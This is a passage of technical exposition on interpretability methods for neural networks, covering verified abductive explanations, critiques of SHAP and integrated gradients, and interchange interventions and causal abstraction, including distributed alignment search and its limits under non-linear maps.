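y ≥ a, y ≥ 0, y ≤ uz, y ≤ a − l(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1.

For a ReLU with input a and output y, these inequalities force y to equal a when the yes-or-no variable z is 1, and to equal 0 when z is 0. The whole network can then be written as linear inequalities with one such variable for each ReLU. In the worst case, each additional ReLU doubles the number of cases to check.

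*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a small network. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its two class scores are h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. The input x₁ ranges from 0 to 0.7, and x₂ ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. At (0.7, 0.2) the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the first class wins. If we let x₂ vary over its range, the first score is at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0. The first class still wins, so the explanation doesn't need x₂. If we also let x₁ vary, it can fall to 0, where h₂ is 0 and the scores tie. The first class is then no longer guaranteed to win, so the explanation is x₁ = 0.7.

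### Telling AND from OR

In the earlier functions of a red breast (x₁) and a thin beak (x₂), an output of 1 means "robin". The photograph shows both features.

For the AND function x₁x₂, the breast must be fixed, because letting it vary allows x₁ = 0, which makes the output 0. The beak must be fixed for the same reason. The rule is therefore "a red breast and a thin beak guarantee 'robin'".

For the OR function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, we can free the breast because the beak alone keeps the output at 1. We can't also free the beak, since both features could then be 0, which would make the output 0. The rule is "a thin beak guarantees 'robin'". If we free the beak first, we get an equally valid rule, "a red breast guarantees 'robin'". The two functions have different rules, although integrated gradients gave both the same scores, ½ and ½.

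The average of the two features needs a threshold before it yields a decision. If the network answers "robin" at 0.5 or above, either feature is enough, as with OR. If it requires more than 0.5, both are necessary, as with AND. Such rules leave out any change in the score that doesn't alter the decision.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision while all the others stay the same. AND has two, the breast alone and the beak alone, while OR has one, the breast and beak together. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, because otherwise we could change the decision without changing the features that are supposed to guarantee it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that a contrastive explanation also identifies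 an adversarial example, since changing those features is enough to change the prediction.

### How large a network a solver can handle

Recent work has made proofs much faster, mostly by avoiding exact calculations where rough ones will do. Gomes and colleagues first compute an interval for every neuron, as in the example above, and run the solver only if the intervals are inconclusive. Boumazouza and colleagues use somewhat tighter bounds to free many pixels at once. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reuses work from earlier checks and handles undecided pixels differently. The table gives average times per explanation.

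| Work | Network | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 12 neurons, 64 features | 19 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 8 neurons, 784 pixels | 7.6 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Small convolutional network for traffic signs | 185 seconds | 7 seconds, or 138 with a proof that the set is minimal |
| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000 ReLUs, handwritten digits | 4.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
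| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000 ReLUs, small colour photographs | 7.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

The extra steps don't always save time. On some of the smallest networks, Gomes and colleagues' method took about twice as long as the original. Queiroz and colleagues split the range of up to three features in half and solve each part separately. On networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, this cut the running time by 40 per cent on one dataset but increased it on another.

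The results for the largest networks are weaker than the word "proof" suggests. On handwritten digits, tested with only three images, De Palma and colleagues' standard explanations fixed an average of 452 of the 784 pixels. The solver found no counterexample for any of these pixels, and each was included only because its check reached the 60-second limit. Their alternative method leaves undecided pixels free in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find, and reports them separately from pixels with counterexamples. On the same three images, it found counterexamples for an average of 207 pixels and left 249 undecided.

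The free pixels can also change only by a limited amount. In the digit experiments they could change by at most a quarter of the brightness range, and in most of the others by much less. A pixel on the robin's breast could therefore be missing from the explanation even if recolouring the breast would change the decision.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tested their search on a small residual network with colour photographs of 1,024 pixels, for which exact methods ran out of time or memory. The search took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre processor. It freed an average of 476 pixels in one configuration and 241 in another, so more than half of the picture remained fixed in both.

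Another option is to build networks that are easier to analyse. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. The number of solver calls for these networks grows only logarithmically. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies networks that allow some interactions between features. The number of calls still grows only linearly if the interactions have a suitable structure. Both papers state that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks.

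Finding the smallest explanation is harder still. A set of two features can be minimal even though a third feature alone would also guarantee the decision, and the deletion procedure may return either set. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, an efficient exact method for finding the smallest set in general networks is unlikely to exist.

### Do attribution scores mislead?

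Researchers who work on logic-based explanations have used them to criticise attribution scores, mainly those from SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, the averaging method from economics. These researchers call a feature relevant if at least one abductive explanation includes it, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that even exact Shapley values can attribute importance to the wrong features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can score higher than relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

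Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is −½ when x₂ is 0 and 1½ when x₂ is 1. At the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant.

SHAP compares average outputs with different features fixed. The average is ¾ with neither fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1¼ with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x₁ raises the average by ¼ if we fix it first and lowers it by ¼ if we fix it second, so its score is 0, even though it is the only relevant feature. Fixing x₂ raises the average by ½ if we fix it first and has no effect if we fix it second, so its score is ¼. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar cases for continuous functions with limited slopes, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP.

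*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) extends the criticism to Shapley scores measured against a baseline, which are closer to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients can conflict with relevance in the same way. Consider

f = x₁ + 2x₂(1 − x₁),

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. On the line from baseline to input, the gradient for x₁ is 1 − 2α, which averages 0, and the gradient for x₂ is 2(1 − α), which averages 1. The irrelevant feature gets the entire score.

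Létoffé and colleagues are right that SHAP's popularity can't establish its rigour, since citations do not show that any particular score is correct. They are replying to a paper that credits SHAP with contributing to discoveries published in leading journals and notes that the original SHAP paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Other researchers suggest that domain experts should check the results. Létoffé and colleagues consider this error-prone for complex models, and an expert's approval would in any case be evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

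A better defence is that the scores measure a feature's average effect, which is different from its relevance. In both examples, x₁ scores 0 because its positive and negative effects cancel, and x₂ does affect the output when x₁ isn't fixed. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading when they conflict with relevance, so their examples prove that average effects differ from relevance, not that the averages are wrong. The averages also depend on assumptions about the data. *The Explanation Game* (2025), another paper in this line of criticism, assumes that features are independent and uniformly distributed, which is seldom true of real data. Relevance has a weakness too, because a feature can count as relevant even if it matters only for a combination of values that never occurs in practice. Still, the criticism refutes one common reading of the scores, that a score of 0 means changing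 the feature can't change the decision.

Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score, computed by a tool called nuSHAP. The score replaces the average output with 1 if the fixed features guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. They compared its top five features with SHAP's, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classified flowers to 0.00 for a convolutional network that classified digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but the high overlap for the flower classifier doesn't fit that conclusion. The low overlap for digits also doesn't show which ranking is better.

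The corrected score also does not distinguish AND from OR, because it gives each feature ½ in both cases. A feature completes the guarantee when it comes second for AND and when it comes first for OR, and each happens in half of the possible orders. Izza and colleagues discuss another score, the share of all abductive explanations that include a feature. It gives each feature 1 for AND and ½ for OR, but computing it exactly requires finding every abductive explanation.

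### Do rules help people?

In a 2021 user study, van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples as ways to explain a system's advice about insulin doses. A typical rule was that the system would have advised a normal dose if the person had drunk one unit of alcohol or less. People who saw rules were significantly better at identifying the factor behind the advice than people who saw no explanation, but no better at predicting what the system would advise. People who saw two examples were no better at either task.

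The researchers suspected that their rules were too narrow to help with prediction, since each applied to only one decision. This would fit earlier work by Lim and colleagues (2009), in which decision rules helped users make the most accurate predictions. Attribution scores may instead lead people to generalize too much. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw Shapley explanations of several decisions drew general conclusions from them that were typically wrong.

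### Long rules, unreadable rules and rival rules

A proved rule for a photograph is usually narrower than the rules in the insulin study. A rule that fixes 452 pixels at their exact values applies to hardly anything except slightly altered copies of that photograph.

Accepting a small risk of error can shorten a rule. Izza and colleagues tested simplified networks that distinguish between two handwritten digits and take only black or white pixels. For 0 and 8, a full guarantee needed 29 pixels on average, while a guarantee for 99 per cent of the possible inputs needed only 10. The shorter rules took 345 seconds to find on average, compared with half a second for the full guarantee, and 11 of 100 attempts ran out of time. The 99 per cent is calculated by counting every way of filling in the other pixels equally. Most of the resulting pictures look like static, so the percentage may be quite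 different for real handwriting.

A rule about even ten pixels is hard to interpret. The credit rule is readable because "employed" and "good loan history" are inputs to the network, but an image classifier has no input called "red breast". We could label such features by hand and fit a decision tree to the labels, but that wouldn't show whether the network detects the same features.

A single rule can also mislead when several are valid. Someone who reads that a red breast guarantees "robin" may conclude that the beak doesn't matter, although in the OR network the beak would be enough by itself. The number of abductive explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, so listing them all is often impractical. A contrastive explanation helps because it shows that both features would have to change for the network to give a different answer.

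### Rules about internal features

The hidden units of networks A and B from the previous section have different roles, but both networks compute the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 1, so any rule about inputs and outputs that is true of one is true of the other. The solver's inequalities include every hidden unit, but the rule it produces includes only the inputs.

We can write rules about hidden units instead. Some extraction methods do this layer by layer, describing each unit in terms of the units below it. The car detector that Olah and colleagues read from a network's weights also amounts to a rule, "windows above wheels". A simpler approach is to train a decision tree on one layer's activations, which might give "if channel 12 is above 2 and channel 40 is above 1, the answer is 'robin'". If the tree's answers closely matched the network's, that would show that these channels carry the relevant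 information, as a successful probe would, but not that the network uses them.

A solver can provide stronger evidence by treating activations as inputs and proving that certain values guarantee the decision. Suppose an output of at least 1 means "robin". In network B the output is 1 − h, where h is the hidden unit, so the rule is "h = 0 guarantees 'robin'". In network A the output is x₁ + x₂ − h. If the solver can vary h independently of the inputs, guaranteeing "robin" requires both x₁ and x₂ to be 1, because x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and h = 1 would give an output of 0.

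These rules distinguish the two networks, but the rule for A looks like an AND although A computes an OR. This happens because of a counterexample that no input can produce, since h is never 1 in network A unless both features are present. A proof about activations therefore has to exclude such impossible combinations, which means including the lower layers in the calculation again.

We can also test rules about activations by intervening. If both features are present and we set h to 1 in network B, the output should fall from 1 to 0. If it does, the rule has correctly predicted an effect of the hidden unit on the decision. But the rule doesn't establish what the unit represents. To replace "channel 12 is above 2" with "the bird has a red breast", we would need separate evidence that channel 12 responds to red breasts and not to fire engines.

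## Testing internal structure by swapping activations

Silencing the hidden unit distinguished networks A and B, which have identical maps and identical rules. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that silencing, or ablation, can show that a network uses a concept but not how. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, is more informative. It replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input.

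### Swapping one activation

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains the technique with a language model that completes sentences about capitals. We run the model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and store its activations. We then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". We run the sentence about Germany again, but replace one component's activation with the stored value from the sentence about France. If "Paris" becomes much more probable, the component carries information that the model uses to choose between the two answers.

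This result doesn't show whether the component represents the country or already represents the answer, "Paris". To distinguish these hypotheses, we could insert the same stored activation while the model processes "The language of Germany is". If the component represents the country, the model should answer "French". If it represents the answer to the first question, the model may well say "Paris". We can test each hypothesis by running many swaps whose outcomes it predicts.

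### From a hypothesis to a score

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed this idea into a test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. Take a network that adds four numbers, and the hypothesis that it first adds the numbers in neighbouring pairs. The test has five steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a simple causal model. Here S₁ = x₁ + x₂, S₂ = x₃ + x₄, and the output is S₁ + S₂.
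2. Pair each intermediate variable with some of the network's activations, for example S₁ with hidden unit h₁ and S₂ with hidden unit h₂. The function that does this is the alignment map.
3. Choose a base input and a source input. Run the causal model on the base, but give S₁ the value it has on the source. With base (3, 4, 5, 2) and source (1, 1, 1, 1), S₁ becomes 2, S₂ stays at 7, and the output is 9.
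4. Do the same in the network, by running it on the base with h₁ set to its value on the source.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

The share of swaps for which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. For N inputs and a swap of S₁, it is

(1/N²) × Σ 1[network on b with h₁ from s = causal model on b with S₁ from s],

where the sum runs over every base b and source s, and 1[…] is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, no swap changes anything, and the formula gives the ordinary accuracy of the network's answers.

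Suppose networks C and D both add the four numbers correctly. Network C computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₃ + x₄, while network D computes h₁ = x₁ + x₃ and h₂ = x₂ + x₄. Both then add h₁ and h₂.

| For the input (3, 4, 5, 2) | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 7 and 7 | 8 and 6 |
| Output | 14 | 14 |
| Plain gradient for the inputs | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients for the inputs, baseline 0 | (3, 4, 5, 2) | (3, 4, 5, 2) |
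| Output with h₁ taken from (1, 1, 1, 1) | 9 | 8 |

As with networks A and B, the input maps and the rules about inputs and outputs are identical for networks C and D. The swap separates them because the second unit still holds 5 + 2 in network C but 4 + 2 in network D.

If the four numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the hypothesis about neighbouring pairs has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent for network C but 6.7 per cent for network D, where the outputs agree only when s₂ − s₃ equals b₂ − b₃. If the numbers can only be 0 or 1, this happens more often, and the accuracy for network D rises to 37.5 per cent. An accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong hypothesis would score on the same inputs.

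We can apply the same procedure to networks A and B. The causal model is x₁ + x₂ − V, where V is 1 if the photograph shows both a red breast and a thin beak. We pair V with the hidden unit. The causal model predicts the output correctly for all 16 combinations of base and source in network A and for 6 of them in network B.

For these examples, the causal model can read its inputs directly. With real photographs, someone would first have to label each picture for its breast and beak, and errors in the labels would lower the accuracy even if the hypothesis were right.

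### What a perfect match means

The causal model is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that the alignment map covers,

τ(network on x with intervention i) = causal model on τ(x) with intervention τ(i),

where τ translates the network's values into those of the causal model. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the causal model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a perfect interchange intervention accuracy for all variables in similar terms: every possible intervention has the same effect in both.

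We find the translation of an activation by running the network. If h₁ is 7 on some input for which S₁ is 7, then τ translates an activation of 7 as "S₁ = 7". No translation of 7 can be right for every input to network D, because its first unit is 7 both for (3, 4, 4, 2), where S₁ is 7, and for (3, 0, 4, 0), where S₁ is 3.

For small problems, we can check every case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Suppose the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), for which the answer is "false". If we replace the first result with the one from a source whose first pair doesn't match, the algorithm predicts "true", because now neither pair counts as matching.

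Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source when one variable is swapped, and 531,441 when both are swapped from separate sources. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set a network's weights by hand to implement the algorithm and confirmed with code that the two matched in every case. They note that looking at the weights of a network trained on this task does not reveal whether it implements the algorithm.

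### Scores for hidden units, and a probe that misleads

Integrated gradients can also score hidden units, but swaps are still useful because the scores don't show which inputs a unit combines. Geiger, Lu and colleagues give the example of a network that adds the inputs (3, 4, 5, 2), with one hidden unit for 3 + 4 and another for 5 + 2. Each unit gets a score of 7, which is its correct contribution to the output of 14, even though the two units combine different inputs.

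In network D the scores would be 8 and 6, so they differ from those in network C for this input. But for (3, 4, 4, 2), they are 7 and 6 in both networks. To find out which numbers go into a unit, we could treat the unit as the output and score the inputs again. For the first unit and the original input, this correctly gives (3, 4, 0, 0) in network C and (3, 0, 5, 0) in network D. This works because these units only add their inputs. If a unit combined a red breast and a thin beak, its scores would again be the same for AND and OR.

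Probes have a different weakness, which is that they can succeed on a unit that the network doesn't use. Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct such a case. We can produce a similar one by giving network D a third unit that computes x₁ + x₂ and connects to the output with a weight of 0. A probe would read x₁ + x₂ from this unit perfectly, which might convince us that the network adds neighbouring numbers.

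Integrated gradients and swaps give consistent results for the unused unit. Its gradient is 0 everywhere, so its score is 0, and replacing its activation never changes the output. For units that the network does use, the score measures the size of a unit's contribution, while a series of swaps tests what that contribution depends on.

Researchers can still use a probe to help choose where to intervene. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues explain that a linear probe picks out directions in the space of activations, and that researchers can swap the activations along those directions to test whether the network uses them.

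### A million swaps between sentences

Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried the method on natural language inference, using sentence pairs with several quantifiers, such as "every" and "some". The labels come from a tree-structured causal model, which works out how the parts of the two sentences relate and combines the results step by step. This gave the researchers a correct algorithm to compare with the networks, although a network could learn to give the right labels in another way.

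They tested two networks. One was based on BERT, a transformer language model, and had the best accuracy on this task at the time. The other was a baseline, a BiLSTM, which is a simpler recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions. To test a pairing between a variable and a place in the network, they ran a swap for every ordered pair of 1,000 examples, a million swaps in all. The order matters because inserting an activation from the first example into the second is a different experiment from the reverse.

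They scored a pairing by the size of the largest group of examples they could find in which swaps between any two members, in both directions, gave the output the causal model predicted. This allows for a causal model that describes the network correctly on only some inputs. The share of successful swaps would show this less clearly. A group of 500 examples accounts for only a quarter of the million swaps, but if a quarter of the swaps succeeded at random, the largest group would have only a handful of members.

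The BERT network implemented parts of the causal model's structure, while the baseline showed no sign of it. BERT's high accuracy alone could not have established this, since networks C and D are equally accurate. The negative result for the baseline is less conclusive because it covers only the pairings the researchers tried. The baseline might have represented the same variables in places or in a form they didn't test.

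### Input attribution as a two-variable model

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later described many older methods in the same terms, by asking which causal model each one tests.

| Method | Causal model |
|---|---|
| Input attribution | Input → output |
| Causal mediation analysis | Input → component → output |
| Ablation | Input → output ← a switch that disables the component |
| Interchange interventions with a full algorithm | Input → the algorithm's intermediate variables → output |

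A two-variable model leaves out internal structure. For the adding networks, it contains only the four numbers and their sum, so it is equally true of C and D. A more elaborate explanation doesn't change this. LIME, for example, can fit a decision tree with many branches, but it fits the tree only to the network's outputs for similar inputs, so the branches need not correspond to anything inside the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues conclude that without further support, such methods reveal nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

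Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a component. If we change the first two numbers in the input (3, 4, 5, 2) both to 1, the output of network C falls from 14 to 9. If we keep the original input and swap in only the new value of h₁, the output also falls to 9, so the whole effect passes through the first unit. In network D, the same swap lowers the output only to 12, because the rest of the effect passes through the second unit.

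Despite these differences, integrated gradients can compute the result of a swap exactly. The proof uses completeness. Let y be the current activations of the units we want to swap, and let the baseline y′ be their activations on the source input. The scores of these units add up to the output with y minus the output with y′, so

output after the swap = original output − Σ scores of the swapped units.

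For network C, the first unit is 7 on the base and 2 on the source, so its score is 5 and the formula gives 14 − 5 = 9. For network D, the score is 8 − 2 = 6 and the formula gives 8. Both results match the earlier ones. With the usual baseline of 0, the scores would be 7 and 8, and the formula would give the effect of setting the unit to 0 instead of swapping it.

The formula holds for all the swapped units together, but not for each one alone. As in the min(x₁, x₂) example, a unit can score 0 even though swapping it alone would change the output. To get the effect of swapping one unit, we would have to recompute its score with the others held at their current values.

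There is little reason to compute swaps with integrated gradients in practice, because the method needs the gradient at many points between the baseline and the current value, whereas a direct swap takes one run on the source and one on the base. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call the integral an inefficient way to compute a swap. Faster gradient methods exist, but they only estimate the result. Even with the proof, the researcher still has to do most of the work, which is to choose the source inputs, propose a causal model and compare its predictions with the results.

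### Variables spread over many neurons

The adding networks have a separate unit for each variable, but trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also take part in representing other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a small network that computes AND. Its inputs are 0 or 1, and its hidden units are

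h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1). Suppose we pair the first input with h₁, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap h₁. The causal model now has two true inputs and predicts "true". But in the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis seems to fail.

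The fault lies in the pairing. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit contains a mixture of both. If we rotate the activations back, we get

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁, y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂.

Now we can swap y₁ alone, rotate the result forward again and let the network finish its computation. The hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the answer is "true", as predicted. The predictions also hold for every other swap.

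In a real layer with hundreds of neurons, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent. For a rotation R, a swap replaces the base activations h_b with

R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s),

where h_s are the source activations, P₁ keeps only the rotated dimensions paired with the variable, and P₀ keeps the others. The search adjusts R until the network's output after each swap is as close as possible to the causal model's prediction. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed throughout. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. The rotation is a linear alignment map, and researchers can also use non-linear ones.

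The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version called Boundless DAS, which learns how many dimensions to swap along with the rotation, and uses it to look for causal mechanisms in Alpaca, a language model.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the original method on networks trained to perfect accuracy on hierarchical equality, with random vectors in place of shapes. They compared three causal models. The first computes whether each pair matches, the second does this only for the first pair, and the third only stores the first object, leaving the rest of the computation to the final step. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy, in per cent, for a network with 32 neurons per layer and 16 dimensions available for the swapped variables. Chance accuracy is about 50 per cent. The last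 column comes from a brute-force search that paired the variables with groups of neighbouring neurons. In the first layer, the whole-neuron pairing closest to the learned rotation did better than this search on the first causal model, at 73 per cent, but worse on the other two.

| Causal model | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Brute-force search, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs compared | 99 | 67 | 53 | 60 |
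| First pair compared | 99 | 65 | 50 | 64 |
| First object stored | 49 | 55 | 52 | 50 |

With the rotation, the match in the first layer is almost perfect, and it reached 100 per cent in a network with 16 neurons per layer. The researchers would probably have concluded without it that the network doesn't compare the pairs separately. The low accuracies in the third layer also fit the hypothesis, because the network may have combined the two comparisons into its answer by then. The second causal model does as well as the first because it describes part of the same algorithm, so a high accuracy doesn't rule out a more detailed account.

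These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they come from the examples used to learn the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. A search over rotations might also find a way to control the output of a network that has learned nothing. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose above it when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

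### Taking a matched variable apart

Even a perfect match can leave it unclear what the activations represent. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a BERT model that classifies whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. "She is in a taxi" entails "she is in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "she is not in a taxi" doesn't entail "she is not in a car". The causal model has two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails its counterpart in the second.

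Distributed alignment search found a perfect match in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, with 256 dimensions for each variable. The closest pairing with whole neurons reached only 51 per cent. A wider search over groups of neurons is hard to assess because the paper prints the same nine results for it in both experiments, apparently by mistake. A natural conclusion would be that BERT represents "the first word entails the second".

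The researchers then learned a second rotation within the 256 dimensions for entailment, to try to divide them further. They found a part that behaved as the identity of the first sentence's word, with an accuracy of 98 per cent. The apparent representation of entailment was close to a pair of separate representations, one for each word. Swapping all 256 dimensions moved both words at once, and the later layers could then work out the relation between them. The output therefore matched the prediction even though this layer had not yet computed the variable in the causal model.

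The same attempt failed on the equality networks. The dimensions for "the first pair matches" contained no separable part that represented the first object, and accuracy stayed at about 51 per cent, so these networks do seem to represent the relation itself.

A component that passes a swap test for "red breast" could be a compound of the same kind, with "red" in some dimensions and "breast" in others. To test this, researchers could learn a rotation that isolates the colour, take only those dimensions from a photograph of a fire engine, and insert them while the network processes a bird with a grey breast. If the robin score rises as much as it does when the source is a photograph of a robin, the network represents the colour separately and combines it with the breast later.

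## When a successful swap test is weak evidence

Interchange interventions need the same scrutiny as saliency maps, because the result of a swap test depends on an alignment map that researchers usually train to make the swaps succeed. If the map is flexible enough, almost any hypothesis can pass the test.

### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm for its task. The proof needs five assumptions:

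- The possible inputs form a list, finite or endless, as texts and digital images do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output follows from some setting of the activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. For a layer with one variable to match, it works roughly as follows:

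1. Describe the layer's activations with new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate identifies the whole input by itself. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs.
2. Pair one coordinate with the variable and leave the others alone.
3. Swap the paired coordinate. It now identifies the source input, while the others still identify the base. No single input produces this combination, so we are free to choose which activations it stands for.
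4. Work out what the algorithm predicts for this base and source, and choose activations that make the rest of the network give that answer.

Every swap then succeeds, because the map contains a table of the right answers. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

Network D, whose hidden units compute x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₄, shows why the assumption about distinct activations matters. The inputs (3, 4, 5, 2) and (5, 4, 3, 2) both give hidden values of 8 and 6, but x₁ + x₂ is 7 for the first and 9 for the second, so no map can recover x₁ + x₂ from the activations. Larger networks lose less information. Sutter and colleagues proved that a randomly initialized transformer almost certainly gives different activations for different inputs, if we ignore rounding. They also tested 1.28 million inputs on a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

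### Matching networks that can't do the task

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps. They returned to the hierarchical equality task, with its two pairs of objects, and used reversible neural networks as non-linear maps. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the third layer, as it had in the original experiments, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in all three. The fall therefore shows only that the comparisons become hard to reach with a linear map, not that they have disappeared.

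The most complex maps also reached more than 80 per cent on networks with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, since they don't solve the task.

One exception was the hypothesis that the network uses the algorithm that stores only the first object, for which accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent even with non-linear maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on just 1,000 swaps, it fitted more than 99 per cent of them, but with 1.28 million it fitted no more than 55 per cent. They concluded that the map probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function that the proof describes.

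Sutter and colleagues also tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialized models of all four sizes. The two smallest models matched the algorithm less well after training than before.

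The test sentences in this experiment were new but reused names from the training sentences. When training and testing used different names, the non-linear map failed on the random model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Testing only on new sentences with the same names would not have revealed this difference.

### What a good explanation should predict

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of computing, physical systems implement computations trivially. Geiger, Harding and Icard keep the loose definition because we can learn how to control the network even from a contrived map. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense explains its behaviour.

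One of their examples is a circuit for the equality task that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but we can work that out because the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two results agree. So with a suitable translation, the circuit also implements the obvious algorithm. But changing one variable of the algorithm can require replacing two of the circuit's computations at once.

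They use generalization to separate good explanations from contrived ones. Suppose a child has learned the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows pointing up or down, provided the child can tell them apart. There is no such reason to expect the circuit to work on arrows, because nothing inside it represents "the second pair matches" in a form that new objects could use. The experiment with new names tested this kind of generalization, and the random model failed.

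Generalization also bears on misrepresentation, one of Harding's three conditions for representation. Suppose a network wrongly treats one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair would match the network perfectly, and if we describe the network that way, it makes no internal mistake. To say it misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simpler algorithms may predict new behaviour better, which would justify the preference.

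Their reply is less convincing on how hard contrived maps are to find. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but the same kind of map reached 100 per cent on random language models.

### How far linear maps help

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which here means rotations or reflections of a layer's activations. The best evidence for it comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of objects, in which the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. Two algorithms solve it:

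- *And-Or-And* checks whether the first two pairs both match, checks whether the last two both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds.
- *And-Or* checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether either outer pair matches, and answers "true" if both checks succeed.

They trained two networks, one to use each algorithm. With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored nearly perfectly, while the other scored about 75 per cent on the And-Or-And network and 65 per cent on the And-Or network. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly. In the largest Pythia model, too, linear maps became more accurate as the model's performance improved during training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout.

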